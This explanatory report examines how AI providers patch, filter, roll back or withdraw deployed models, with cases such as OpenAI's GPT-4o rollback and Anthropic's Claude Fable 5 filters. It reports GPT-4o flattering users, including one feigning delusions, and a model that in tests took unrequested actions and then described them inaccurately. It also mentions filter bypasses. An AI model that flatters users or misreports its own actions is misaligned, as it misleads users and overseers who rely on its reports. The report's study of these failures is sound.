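# When AI providers may change or suspend a deployed model for safety reasons

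## What a provider can change in a deployed model, and why customers object

A deployed model is an AI model that customers are already using. Most businesses that build on one never hold a copy of it. Instead, their software sends requests over the internet, through a connection called an API, to computers run by the model's developer or a cloud company, and receives answers back. The developer, or provider, can therefore change what customers get without touching their systems. Providers use this power to fix faults, block dangerous uses and, occasionally, shut a model down. Customers chose the model for how it behaved when they tested it, and many would like it to keep behaving that way.

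Suppose an insurer uses a model to sort claims. Each claim arrives as a form, a letter and some photographs, and the model puts it in one of three queues: pay, ask for more documents, or refer to a fraud investigator. Before going live, the insurer ran the model on several thousand old claims and compared the results with how experienced staff had sorted them. The insurer believes it bought the behaviour it saw in that test.

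### The layers of the service

The insurer's staff use "the model" to mean several components that work together, and a change to any of them can move a claim from one queue to another.

The most basic part of a deployed model is its weights, the billions of numbers, set in training, that turn an input such as an insurance claim into an answer. In a hosted service, only the provider can change the weights, by training a new version. A snapshot is a dated, fixed version of the weights that a customer can request by name. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot without the customer doing anything. Customers can instead keep calling one snapshot, which is known as version pinning. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company updated the model behind its alias "chat-latest" on October 7, 2026 and again on November 24, each time recommending other models for products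 in regular use. Google promises two weeks' notice by email before it changes the version behind a "latest" alias. An insurer that calls an alias and doesn't read such notices will notice a new model only through changes in its claims queues, if at all.

A model's name doesn't always show whether the model behind it can change. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" was an alias, whereas "claude-sonnet-4-6", which has the same format, is a snapshot. Anthropic commits to not updating the weights or configuration behind a snapshot's name. Google says only that its stable models "usually don't change".

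A model's behavior depends on its system prompt as well as its weights. The system prompt is a block of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words. Anthropic revises the prompt in its own apps, but Anthropic's *System prompts* states that these revisions do not reach the API, where customers supply their own instructions. Anthropic can therefore change the instructions if claims staff paste letters into the Claude app, but the insurer controls them if its software calls the API. A system prompt can affect behavior more than its size suggests. When the chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks in July 2025, its developer xAI blamed an outdated instruction in the system prompt rather than the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

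Safety filters are separate systems, often small classifier models, that block or redirect requests and answers judged dangerous. The provider sets them and can retrain them without changing the model's name or weights. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model. It acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the new filter would block more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A filter aimed at hackers is less likely to disrupt an insurer's work than a software firm's, but an insurance claim about a contaminated laboratory could plausibly trigger a filter aimed at biological weapons.

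The insurer would notice a blocked request only if its programmers had written the software to check for one. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a blocked request comes back as a normal response, not an error, with a field marking it as a refusal and usually another naming the policy area. If the filter acts before the model has produced anything, the response is empty. Software that checks only for errors would count the claim as processed.

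Routing is the provider's choice of which model or machine handles a request. The most important case for safety is fallback, which sends a request to another model, usually a less capable one, when the chosen model is blocked or unavailable. On Anthropic's API, the insurer can name up to three fallback models that it has tested, or accept a default that Anthropic picks and may later revise. After one fallback, later requests in the same conversation may go straight to the substitute for about an hour. Each response includes the name of the model that answered, but if the insurer never records it, it may be unable to tell months later which model sorted which claim. Anthropic's built-in fallback covers only requests blocked by a filter. If the chosen model is overloaded, the customer gets an error and has to arrange its own substitute.

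Providers can also change the software around the weights. Anthropic says the request router, the filters and the sampling logic (the rule for choosing each next word) may change under a fixed model name, with occasional, minor effects. At other providers, the effects can be larger. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how both models took in images and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. An insurer that sorts photographs of dented cars would benefit from the fix, but could no longer rely on tests from those three days.

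The outermost layer is account access, meaning the keys and permissions that let the insurer's software use the service. The service's operator can cut or limit them, and the customer notices at once because every request fails. Providers can also make narrower stops. For example, OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-6 Astra checks for signs of misaligned behaviour during long tasks and can halt a single conversation for review.

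### Four acts that contracts run together

A clause allowing the provider to "modify or suspend the service" covers four quite different acts.

When the provider changes the model, different weights do the sorting, and the insurer has to test again because its old test covered a different model. A rollback, which returns users to an earlier version after a faulty update, also changes the model, but it is less disruptive for customers who had tested the earlier version. OpenAI rolled back an update in April 2025 after it made ChatGPT flatter its users.

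Changing the filters doesn't change the model's weights, so the model should treat claims that pass the filters as it did before, and most of the insurer's test remains valid. The insurer still needs to know which claims no longer pass and where they go instead.

Suspending one customer leaves the model and its filters unchanged, and other customers can keep using them. The cause is usually something the customer did or failed to do. In *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, reserves the right to suspend a customer that breaks the applicable terms or does not answer its questions about suspected misuse. A suspension that the operator imposes at once, with little or no warning, is an emergency suspension. The insurer may regain access by contesting the facts or correcting its conduct.

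Withdrawal takes a model away from everyone because of a danger or a legal order. No single customer can restore access by behaving well, so the insurer's only useful preparation is to have another model ready. Withdrawal differs from retirement, which is the planned end of a model's availability. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives a current example of retirement. On November 23, 2026, the company told developers that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027, after which requests to the model will fail.

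When its requests start failing, the insurer cannot tell from the failures alone whether the provider has suspended its account or withdrawn the model. Providers' wording does not help much either. When Anthropic cut off Fable 5 for all users in June 2026 to comply with a US export control order, it said it had "suspended access", though for customers this was a temporary withdrawal. A contract that gives the insurer a right to appeal a "suspension" should make clear whether the term includes such a withdrawal, where the insurer has nothing to appeal.

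### Who runs the computers

How much of this a provider can do in practice depends on where the weights sit.

If the insurer uses the provider's own API, the provider controls every layer except the instructions the insurer writes. It can retrain a filter overnight or close the model to everyone without anyone else's agreement.

A cloud platform puts a second company between the developer and the customer. Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers many developers' models, is the best documented case. AWS sets its own end dates for most of the models there, and its *Model lifecycle* tells Bedrock customers to disregard the dates published by developers such as Anthropic. AWS also runs its own misuse detection and decides whom to suspend. The insurer is a little better protected on Bedrock, since a retirement announced by Anthropic does not by itself end the model there.

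Using a model through a cloud platform gives customers little protection from changes the provider makes for safety reasons. Anthropic's filters also apply on Bedrock, where AWS's sample refusal from Fable 5 cites Anthropic's usage policy as the reason for the block. For OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, AWS has adopted OpenAI's own retirement terms, including the exceptions for safety and compliance. The software news site InfoQ reported in *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic asked AWS in June 2026 to revoke all users' access to Fable 5, three days after launch. Anthropic doesn't need to ask another company to suspend a model on its own API, but a cloud company seems unlikely to refuse such a request when the reason is a government order. The extra step may affect customers more when access is being restored. Anthropic gave July 1 as the date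 for restoring Fable 5 on its own services, but for the cloud platforms it promised only to move as quickly as possible.

The company that bills a customer for a model may not be the one that operates it. On the same day, AWS (2026) announced access to Fable 5 through Bedrock and through Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates and AWS only bills for. An insurer could buy either service through the same Amazon account, but its choice would determine which company could change or suspend the model.

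Some developers publish model weights for anyone to download, as OpenAI has done with gpt-oss-120b. Once the insurer has the weights on its own servers, OpenAI can issue a warning and offer a corrected version, but it cannot install the correction, add a filter or see the requests. It may still have legal claims under the licence, but these are slow and need evidence that the developer will seldom have. If the insurer runs the same model through Bedrock instead, AWS has some control. It can cut off the insurer's access to Bedrock, although it exempts gpt-oss-120b from the storage of flagged traffic that it applies to OpenAI's closed models.

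| | Provider's own API | Copy on a cloud platform | Weights the customer holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the model | Provider acts alone | Provider supplies a new version, cloud company offers it | Customer decides whether to install it |
| Change the filters | Provider acts alone | Provider changes its own; cloud company may add others | Customer decides |
| Suspend one customer | Provider cuts access | Cloud company cuts access | No switch exists; provider can only enforce the licence |
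| Withdraw from everyone | Provider cuts access | Provider asks, cloud company cuts access | Provider can stop new downloads; existing copies keep running |

Holding the weights gives the insurer the stability it wanted, but the insurer then has to learn of any dangerous fault in the model and fix it itself, and few insurers employ people who could make the fix.

### What each side stands to lose

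Customers object to replacement models because they have to account for changed results, even when the new model is no worse. Suppose an insurer's old snapshot sent 4% of claims to fraud investigators and its replacement sends 6%. On 10,000 claims a month, that is 200 more people under suspicion. The new model may be right about all of them, but the insurer still has to explain the increase to its regulator, and perhaps to the companies whose staff it covers. Its test records also describe a model it no longer uses. OpenAI accepts this point in *Deprecations*, where it justifies its notice periods by the time customers need to assess a replacement, test their applications and switch to the new model.

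Changes to a deployed model can also create compliance work for customers. When Fable 5 came to Bedrock in June 2026, customers who wanted to use it had to let Anthropic keep prompts and answers for 30 days. According to InfoQ, this meant that a regulated company had to amend its data-processing agreements, add an entry to its list of firms that handle its data, and review the legal basis for each use. AWS now says that it stores this data itself and does not share it with the model's developer. That is probably better for customers, but a compliance team that had finished its review in June would have had to reopen it.

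Providers cannot find every danger before release. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its evaluations "won't catch everything" and that some problems first appear in real use. Anthropic expects people to keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request that get past a model's safeguards, and plans to keep updating its filters as they do. A provider that promised never to change its filters would have to leave known weaknesses unfixed.

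Delay does more harm when a model is widely used. A claims handler who misreads the policy gets only their own cases wrong, but a fault in a hosted model is present for every customer at once. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Jailbreaks also spread widely, because once somebody posts one online, anyone with access to the model can try it.

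But a faulty fix reaches as many customers as a faulty model. Grok's failure and ChatGPT's flattery both began with updates. Scale is a reason to let providers act fast, but also a reason for customers to want warning and a way to return to the previous version. Anthropic's current terms are a compromise that keeps the weights fixed but allows the filters to change. This protects the insurer from a silent change of model, which is probably the change it would find hardest to detect, but not from a filter that starts blocking its claims or from the loss of the model.

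## Choosing between a patch, a rollback and a withdrawal

When a provider discovers a dangerous fault in a deployed model, it needs a response strong enough to correct the fault without needlessly cutting off customers who are using the model safely. The choice depends mainly on the kind of fault, but also on what the provider prepared beforehand.

### The range of corrections

The table lists corrections from mildest to most severe. The times for a system prompt change and a rollback come from OpenAI's repair of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025. The other times are rough estimates, because providers rarely publish such figures.

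| Correction | Time to take effect | What it can fix | What it breaks for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt change | Hours | Tone and other broad habits | Style shifts without warning; customers who write their own prompts get no benefit |
| Filter change | Hours for a simple block, weeks for a retrained classifier | Dangerous requests and answers that a filter can recognise | Some harmless requests fail |
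| Usage limits | Minutes to hours | The scale of misuse, but not its cause | Large batches and long-running tasks stall |
| Restriction to vetted users | Hours if the provider already has a list, weeks if not | Misuse by strangers | Everyone off the list loses the model |
| Rollback | About a day | Faults that came with the latest update | The update's improvements disappear, and customers who had adapted to it must test again |
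| Full withdrawal | Minutes to hours | Further harm from copies the provider controls | Every product without a fallback stops |

Withdrawing a model can be faster than rolling it back, even though withdrawal is the more severe correction. To withdraw a model, the provider only has to stop answering requests, whereas a rollback requires putting another model in its place without interrupting the service.

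If an update makes the insurer's claims-sorting model accept everything in a claimant's letter as true, rolling back the update should work. A filter would help little, because the resulting bad answers look much like any others. Usage limits would only slow the flow of bad decisions, and vetting users is pointless when the insurer is honest. If somebody instead finds a jailbreak that gets the same model to explain how to grow a pathogen, a rollback would probably fail, since the previous version may well have the same weakness. A filter or a list of approved users could stop the misuse and let the insurer keep using the model.

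Rollback suits faults that a recent change introduced. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that engineers resolved 15.2% of incidents this way. They were reversing changes to code and configuration, which is simpler than replacing a model, but both kinds of rollback require that something has changed and that the earlier version was sound.

Providers can also combine corrections. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that lets customers send more prompts per hour. Some users then build automated agents on the model and use them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it approved in advance, such as emergency services and energy firms. In another scenario, attackers get past a company's filters faster than it can patch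 them. The company considers keeping the model open to approved customers, but attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it withdraws the model from everyone.

The same paper lists narrower limits on what a model can do. A provider might stop it from browsing the web, stop customers from training it further on their own data, or shorten its context window, which is the amount of text it can take in at once. Even these limits can be disruptive. An insurer's software, for example, would stop working if its claim files no longer fit in the window.

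### A 2023 plan for correcting deployed models

O'Brien, Ee and Williams worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. When they wrote, there was very little public work on what to do after a dangerous model had been deployed. They borrowed their approach from cybersecurity, where companies have long planned for intrusions they fail to prevent, and they divide the response into four stages.

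The developer first prepares by working out how its model could cause a catastrophe, deciding what evidence would trigger a correction, and writing down who may order one. For example, evidence that somebody had used the model to design a new pathogen would trigger an emergency meeting. The developer might then keep the model open only to safety-critical customers and move everyone else to the previous generation until it had a fix. Some corrections must be automatic, because a filter that waits for human approval will act too late. For others, one suggestion is to let several people order a stop, as on Toyota's production line, where any worker can pull a cord to stop work. In one scenario, the security team shuts down a model while the chief executive is asleep, as the company's written plan allows.

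The paper also recommends that developers and customers agree in advance on fallbacks, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Contracts should expressly permit corrections and allow exceptions to any uptime guarantee, so that a developer does not feel pressed to bring back a dangerous model to meet its service targets.

In the second stage, monitoring and analysis, the developer keeps testing the deployed model, monitors its inputs and outputs, and collects reports from users, researchers and the press. Staff then separate real incidents from false alarms. Too many false alarms can teach staff to ignore warnings, or lead the company to withdraw a model unnecessarily. The paper proposes a low threshold for gentle corrections, such as filtering answers, and a high one for a shutdown.

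In the third stage, execution, the developer alerts the relevant authorities, judges how serious the incident is, and starts both containment and remediation. Containment limits the immediate damage, perhaps by closing one user's account. Remediation removes the cause, which may require retraining and take much longer. Meanwhile, customers whose services could endanger people if they failed should be notified first and switch to their fallbacks.

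Recovery and follow-up come last. The paper sets an "extremely high bar" for bringing back a model that has proved capable of causing a catastrophe, and ideally outside testers would check the repair. The developer also tells the remaining customers what happened, considers refunds or credits, and investigates why its earlier checks missed the fault.

Much of this is ordinary good practice in other industries, but an AI company might hesitate to do it, and O'Brien and colleagues give several reasons why. Withdrawing a model breaks customers' products and damages the company's reputation. The company loses the model's revenue during the outage, and some customers will switch permanently to a competitor. Customers may also sue if their contract didn't clearly reserve the company's right to withdraw the model.

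Competition discourages withdrawals because a cautious company bears the cost while a less cautious rival keeps selling. If freely downloadable models will soon have the same dangerous abilities, withdrawing a model may delay their spread only briefly. Competing companies also have reason to play down risks before release, which leaves more faults to correct afterwards. Service credits, clear explanations and older models as substitutes could soften the losses from a withdrawal. A mutual insurance fund, like those shipowners use, could also cover part of the cost when a member has to pull a model.

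They were particularly worried that withdrawals would become rarer as customers came to depend on models. Microsoft had pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta had pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses could have built on either. The 2026 withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 doesn't show whether the worry was justified, because Anthropic was complying with a government order and the model had been out for only three days.

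Company safety policies have since included parts of the plan, though not necessarily because of it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, quotes several examples in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic's policy required the company to show that, for its more dangerous models, it would find and fix jailbreaks quickly enough to prevent a meaningful increase in risk. It also called for criteria for giving trusted users a version with fewer safeguards. Google DeepMind's policy provided for updating its safety case, the written argument that a model is acceptably safe, when monitoring after release made that necessary. Any material update had to go back to an internal governance body for review.

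The companies were much vaguer about who would order a severe correction, and when. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve such policies against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and often left unclear who would make the final decision. The scores measure only what companies put in writing, so a company could be better prepared than a customer could tell from reading its policy.

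More recent work suggests that practice is still uneven. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes incident response as "fragmented and sometimes improvised" and calls for standard plans and for tools that could automatically return a system to a version known to be safe. *AI Debris* (2026) argues that procurement contracts should set out a formal process for withdrawing AI systems, including who is responsible for any remaining risk. It also warns that unless the law protects companies from some of the consequences of candour, those that agree to investigate their own failures will mostly be the ones with the least to hide.

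### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

The best documented rollback of a widely used model concerned sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. In April 2025, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI had made several major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024.

The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to prompts, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, so this signal probably made the model more agreeable. It also weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's early assessment was that other changes, including better use of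 memory and fresher data, may also have contributed, though each had looked beneficial when tested alone.

The update then passed OpenAI's checks. The company's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions before release, covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and general chat. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but the release process had no test for it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reported that Anthropic had already developed such a test in 2022.

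OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. According to four employees, users preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. This was weak evidence that the update was good, because the training had rewarded the model for pleasing users and the A/B tests measured whether it did.

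OpenAI acknowledged that some expert testers who tried the model by hand thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but said nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in that testing. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries remembered a clearer warning, and three of them described a Slack channel that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created to discuss the problem. Either way, managers had to weigh a few people's impressions against good test scores and happy users, and they chose to launch, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

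The rollout began on April 24 and finished on April 25. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for April 25 mentions "subtle changes" that made GPT-4o more proactive, but not the new reward signal.

Over the weekend, OpenAI watched early usage while users posted examples of GPT-4o's responses online. VentureBeat (2025) reported one in which the model praised a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick as genius and suggested investing $30,000. In a more worrying example, it praised the clarity and self-trust of a user who was pretending to have paranoid delusions. On Sunday, April 27, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic (Live Science, *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, 2025). Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt.

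On Monday, April 28, OpenAI began a full rollback to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. On Tuesday, the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced that the rollback was done and attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI published a detailed account of the training and the failed checks on Friday, May 2.

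### How the fault came to light and how OpenAI repaired it

On Friday, OpenAI had no measurement that could have shown the update was faulty. It relied on complaints, and by Sunday there were enough to be convincing. A few weeks later, on June 6, 2025, OpenAI announced that it was rolling back a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring tools had detected a rise in flagged content. Those tools would probably have missed most of GPT-4o's flattery, since praise for a bad business idea breaks no content rule. For the same reason, a contract that let a provider act only when a safety score crossed a fixed threshold might not have covered the GPT-4o rollback.

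OpenAI changed the system prompt first because it could do so in a few hours without replacing the model. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) reproduces both versions. The old one included the instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one included instructions to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee initially blamed the old prompt for the fault. The company later confirmed that the phrase about the user's vibe was not the cause, and that the new prompt was a stopgap during the rollback.

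A patch can therefore reduce the harm even when the provider is wrong about the cause. The risk is that the provider takes the improvement as proof of its diagnosis and stops there. OpenAI didn't stop there, and its staff knew the limits of the method. VentureBeat reported that Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, told users that system prompts were too blunt a tool for subtle behaviour such as disagreeing gracefully.

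A more serious weakness of the rollback was that the version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported. Altman had said as much when he criticised the last couple of updates. OpenAI had released this version, known internally as GG, in late March, and didn't want to go back further because it would lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG was probably less sycophantic than the withdrawn update, and OpenAI described its responses as "more balanced".

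That may still have been a reasonable choice for a weekend emergency, but OpenAI should not have stopped there, because a test for sycophancy was still unfinished and the company could not say precisely how much better GG was. A provider that discovers a new kind of fault needs to check older versions for it, including any it had considered safe. GPT-5, which was less inclined to validate users, did not replace GPT-4o as the default until August. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Some of these cases led to lawsuits, but the Times did not trace them to particular versions.

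A rollback that removes a fault can also remove something customers value. Jang said that some users had liked the livelier GPT-4o for brainstorming and design. The published account is about ChatGPT, which leaves open whether business customers who had pinned a snapshot received the faulty update.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

In its May 2 report, OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the update proactively because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes had said too little. It promised to announce updates to ChatGPT's models "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain the known limitations of incremental updates as well as major launches. It also promised to treat bad behaviour, such as deception, as a reason to block a launch even if other measurements looked good.

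OpenAI has announced many small changes since then, but its record has gaps. Its release notes for May 12, 2025 include a small change to GPT-4o's instructions for creating images. The entry for a June 7 voice update lists lower audio quality and occasional unintended sounds as known limitations. But the notes record the June 6 rollback of an o4-mini version without recording its deployment a few days earlier.

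Two larger changes that year surprised users. GPT-4o disappeared from ChatGPT without warning when GPT-5 launched in August, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle auto fast and thinking modes*. In September, OpenAI began testing a system that moved sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model, one message at a time. The Decoder found that ChatGPT did not notify users of these switches and named the active model only if they asked. Paying customers complained that they could not turn the switching off, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching*.

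OpenAI had mentioned beforehand that it planned to switch models during conversations. But Nick Turley, its head of ChatGPT, explained the live test only after what he called "strong reactions" from users, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. The release notes described the switching on October 3. A change of model in the middle of a conversation matters to a customer at least as much as a new version, but a promise to announce "updates" doesn't make clear whether such a change is included.

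The pattern continued in 2026. On January 22, OpenAI announced a change to GPT-5.2's personality prompt, which it might once have made quietly. It also gave two weeks' notice before removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February. On January 10, however, it had shortened GPT-5.2's reasoning time, and the only release notes entry about this is dated February 4. The change also accidentally shortened the "Extended" setting, so users who had chosen that setting for more careful answers got less reasoning for more than three weeks.

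OpenAI has done less to keep its promise about limitations. Entries for updates to the everyday "Instant" models in February, March and May 2026 describe better tone, clearer answers and fewer irritating phrases. None has a section on known limitations like the one for the voice update, although the May entry did warn that the new version would no longer support canvas, a tool for editing documents and code. OpenAI was still publishing dated entries in its *ChatGPT release notes* at the end of October 2026, so customers can at least find out about many changes afterwards.

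There is better evidence for the promise to block launches over bad behaviour. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reported that, in tests, the model could do things the user had not asked for and then describe its actions inaccurately. In spring 2025, OpenAI had used its deception tests mainly to track progress, and they did not directly block launches. Holding back a new model is still easier than withdrawing an old one, because no customer has built on the new model yet.

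## Tightening safety filters on a model already in use

Providers seldom roll back or withdraw a model, but they often adjust its safety filters. Anthropic changed the filters on Claude Fable 5 at least three times in the two months after launching it in June 2026. Each change affected which requests the model answered, but not its name or weights.

### How a filter's threshold works

A safety filter estimates how likely each request, and often each answer, is to be dangerous, and blocks anything that scores above a threshold the provider sets. Some filters work in two stages. On Claude Opus 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a small detector called a probe checks the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model for a closer look. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a letter from a claimant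 could trigger a block even if the insurer's own instructions were harmless.

Claude Fable 5's safety filters are separate from its weights. Anthropic offers the same weights as Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted organisations, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that only Fable 5 includes the filters. A customer who pins Fable 5 fixes only the weights, so Anthropic can retrain the filters without breaking its promise to keep the weights unchanged.

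Lowering the threshold at which a filter blocks requests catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Since dangerous requests are rare, even an accurate filter can block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous, and its filter catches 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Each day, the filter would block 990 dangerous requests and 9,990 harmless ones.

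| Filter | Dangerous requests stopped | Dangerous requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 990 | 10 | 9,990 | 91% |
| Lower threshold | 999 | 1 | 29,970 | 97% |
| Retrained, with 85% fewer false alarms | 990 | 10 | about 1,500 | 60% |

In the second row, the provider has lowered the threshold until the filter catches 99.9% of dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 3% of harmless ones. The filter now stops nine more dangerous requests a day and blocks 19,980 more harmless ones. That might be a good trade if the nine requests could help somebody make a biological weapon, but a bad one if they were attempts to write spam.

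The third row assumes that retraining has made the filter better at telling the two kinds of request apart, so it raises fewer false alarms without missing more dangerous requests. A provider could also cut false alarms by raising the threshold for blocking, which lets more dangerous requests through. Customers and regulators can't tell which of these happened unless the provider also reports how many of the dangerous requests the filter still catches.

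Retraining is also the usual way to close a newly discovered bypass. When Anthropic added stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons in 2025, it planned to respond to a bypass by generating artificial examples resembling it and training a new classifier on them. It acknowledged that its protections might sometimes block legitimate requests.

### Fable 5's filters from June to September 2026

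At launch, Fable 5's filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). Anthropic's own apps sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model at the time, and notified the user.

Anthropic had deliberately set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this over-blocking a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The margin is useful because many bypasses get only slightly past a filter, so someone who finds one may reach answers blocked only out of caution without reaching the dangerous ones.

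Anthropic reported at launch that the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes both correct blocks and false alarms, and it is a share of sessions, not requests. If every session had 20 requests and blocks occurred at random, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests.

Anthropic said in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, so a biology teacher would have run into the filter constantly, while many other users would never have seen it. The day after launch, a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the filter sent the question to the weaker model. By the time the newsletter published *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, the same question got a normal answer. Anthropic may have adjusted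 the filter in between, but one question asked twice is weak evidence of a change.

Anthropic defended the broad biology filter by arguing that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology. This is a reasonable argument for a new model, because nobody has built on it yet. It is weaker when a provider tightens a filter later, because customers may already depend on the model answering requests that the filter will start to block.

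Anthropic tightened Fable 5's cybersecurity filter when the model returned on July 1, after a government order had taken it offline. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite the filter. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one known technique, so it doesn't measure how well the filter catches other dangerous requests. Anthropic also did not say how many more harmless coding and debugging requests would fail.

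By Anthropic's account, closing this gap did little for safety. Anthropic found in tests that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it described the work that the technique made possible as routine defence. The new filter therefore caused more false alarms for programmers while blocking something that Anthropic did not consider dangerous. It may still have been worthwhile if it helped to bring the model back, but that is a different justification from preventing attacks.

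After the model returned, Anthropic published a more useful description of what the cybersecurity filter should do. The filter should block all prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, as well as high-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, such as breaking into a system to test its security. Anthropic expected to allow many lower-risk requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, but still block a large fraction of them. It did not intend to block benign work, such as debugging. A software firm whose debugging requests are blocked can point to this description to show that the block is a mistake.

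In August, Anthropic loosened the biology filter. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier blocks, describing harmless uses in detail and asking experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then generated training data from those rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and professional research that could be misused. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Questions about symptoms or lab results would now usually reach Fable 5, while virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

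In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announced the next version, described the 85% as a reduction in how often the filter fired on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. In August, the same figure had covered all biology-related fallbacks, including those Anthropic still considered correct. Both statements can be true only if nearly all of the original blocks were on harmless elementary questions. That is plausible for a filter that stopped almost everything, but customers shouldn't have to work it out. Neither post gives the number of remaining false alarms or the share of dangerous requests the new filter catches.

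In the September announcement, Anthropic also promised Claude Code users that the cybersecurity filter would intervene about 60% less often per session than on Fable 5. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool, so the figure may not hold for other software. Part of the reduction came from Anthropic's decision to let the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write programs that exploit them. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) treated the changes as a response to a major complaint from developers. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

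Loosening a filter can also make a customer's earlier test results out of date. Suppose the insurer tested Fable 5 in July with Opus 4.8 as its fallback. Many medical claims would have triggered the biology filter, so Opus 4.8 would have selected which of those patients' claims to refer to a fraud investigator. After the August change, Fable 5 would have sorted most of them instead, even though the insurer had not changed its software and Anthropic had not changed Fable 5.

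The date of the change also depended on where the customer bought the model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* gives August 6 for the company's own services and lists Amazon Bedrock and the other cloud platforms as "to follow". For a time, two insurers could have requested the same model for the same claim and received answers from different models.

### The safeguard that Anthropic hid from users

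Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that Anthropic did not want users to notice. If someone asked for help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful. The company disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card, a report on its abilities and safety tests, but would not tell users when it happened.

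According to the original description, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic might alter the user's prompt, steer the model's internal activity, or fine-tune a small part of the model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The safeguard went further than an ordinary filter, which blocks a request or sends it elsewhere, because Anthropic would supply a weakened version of Fable 5 under the usual name.

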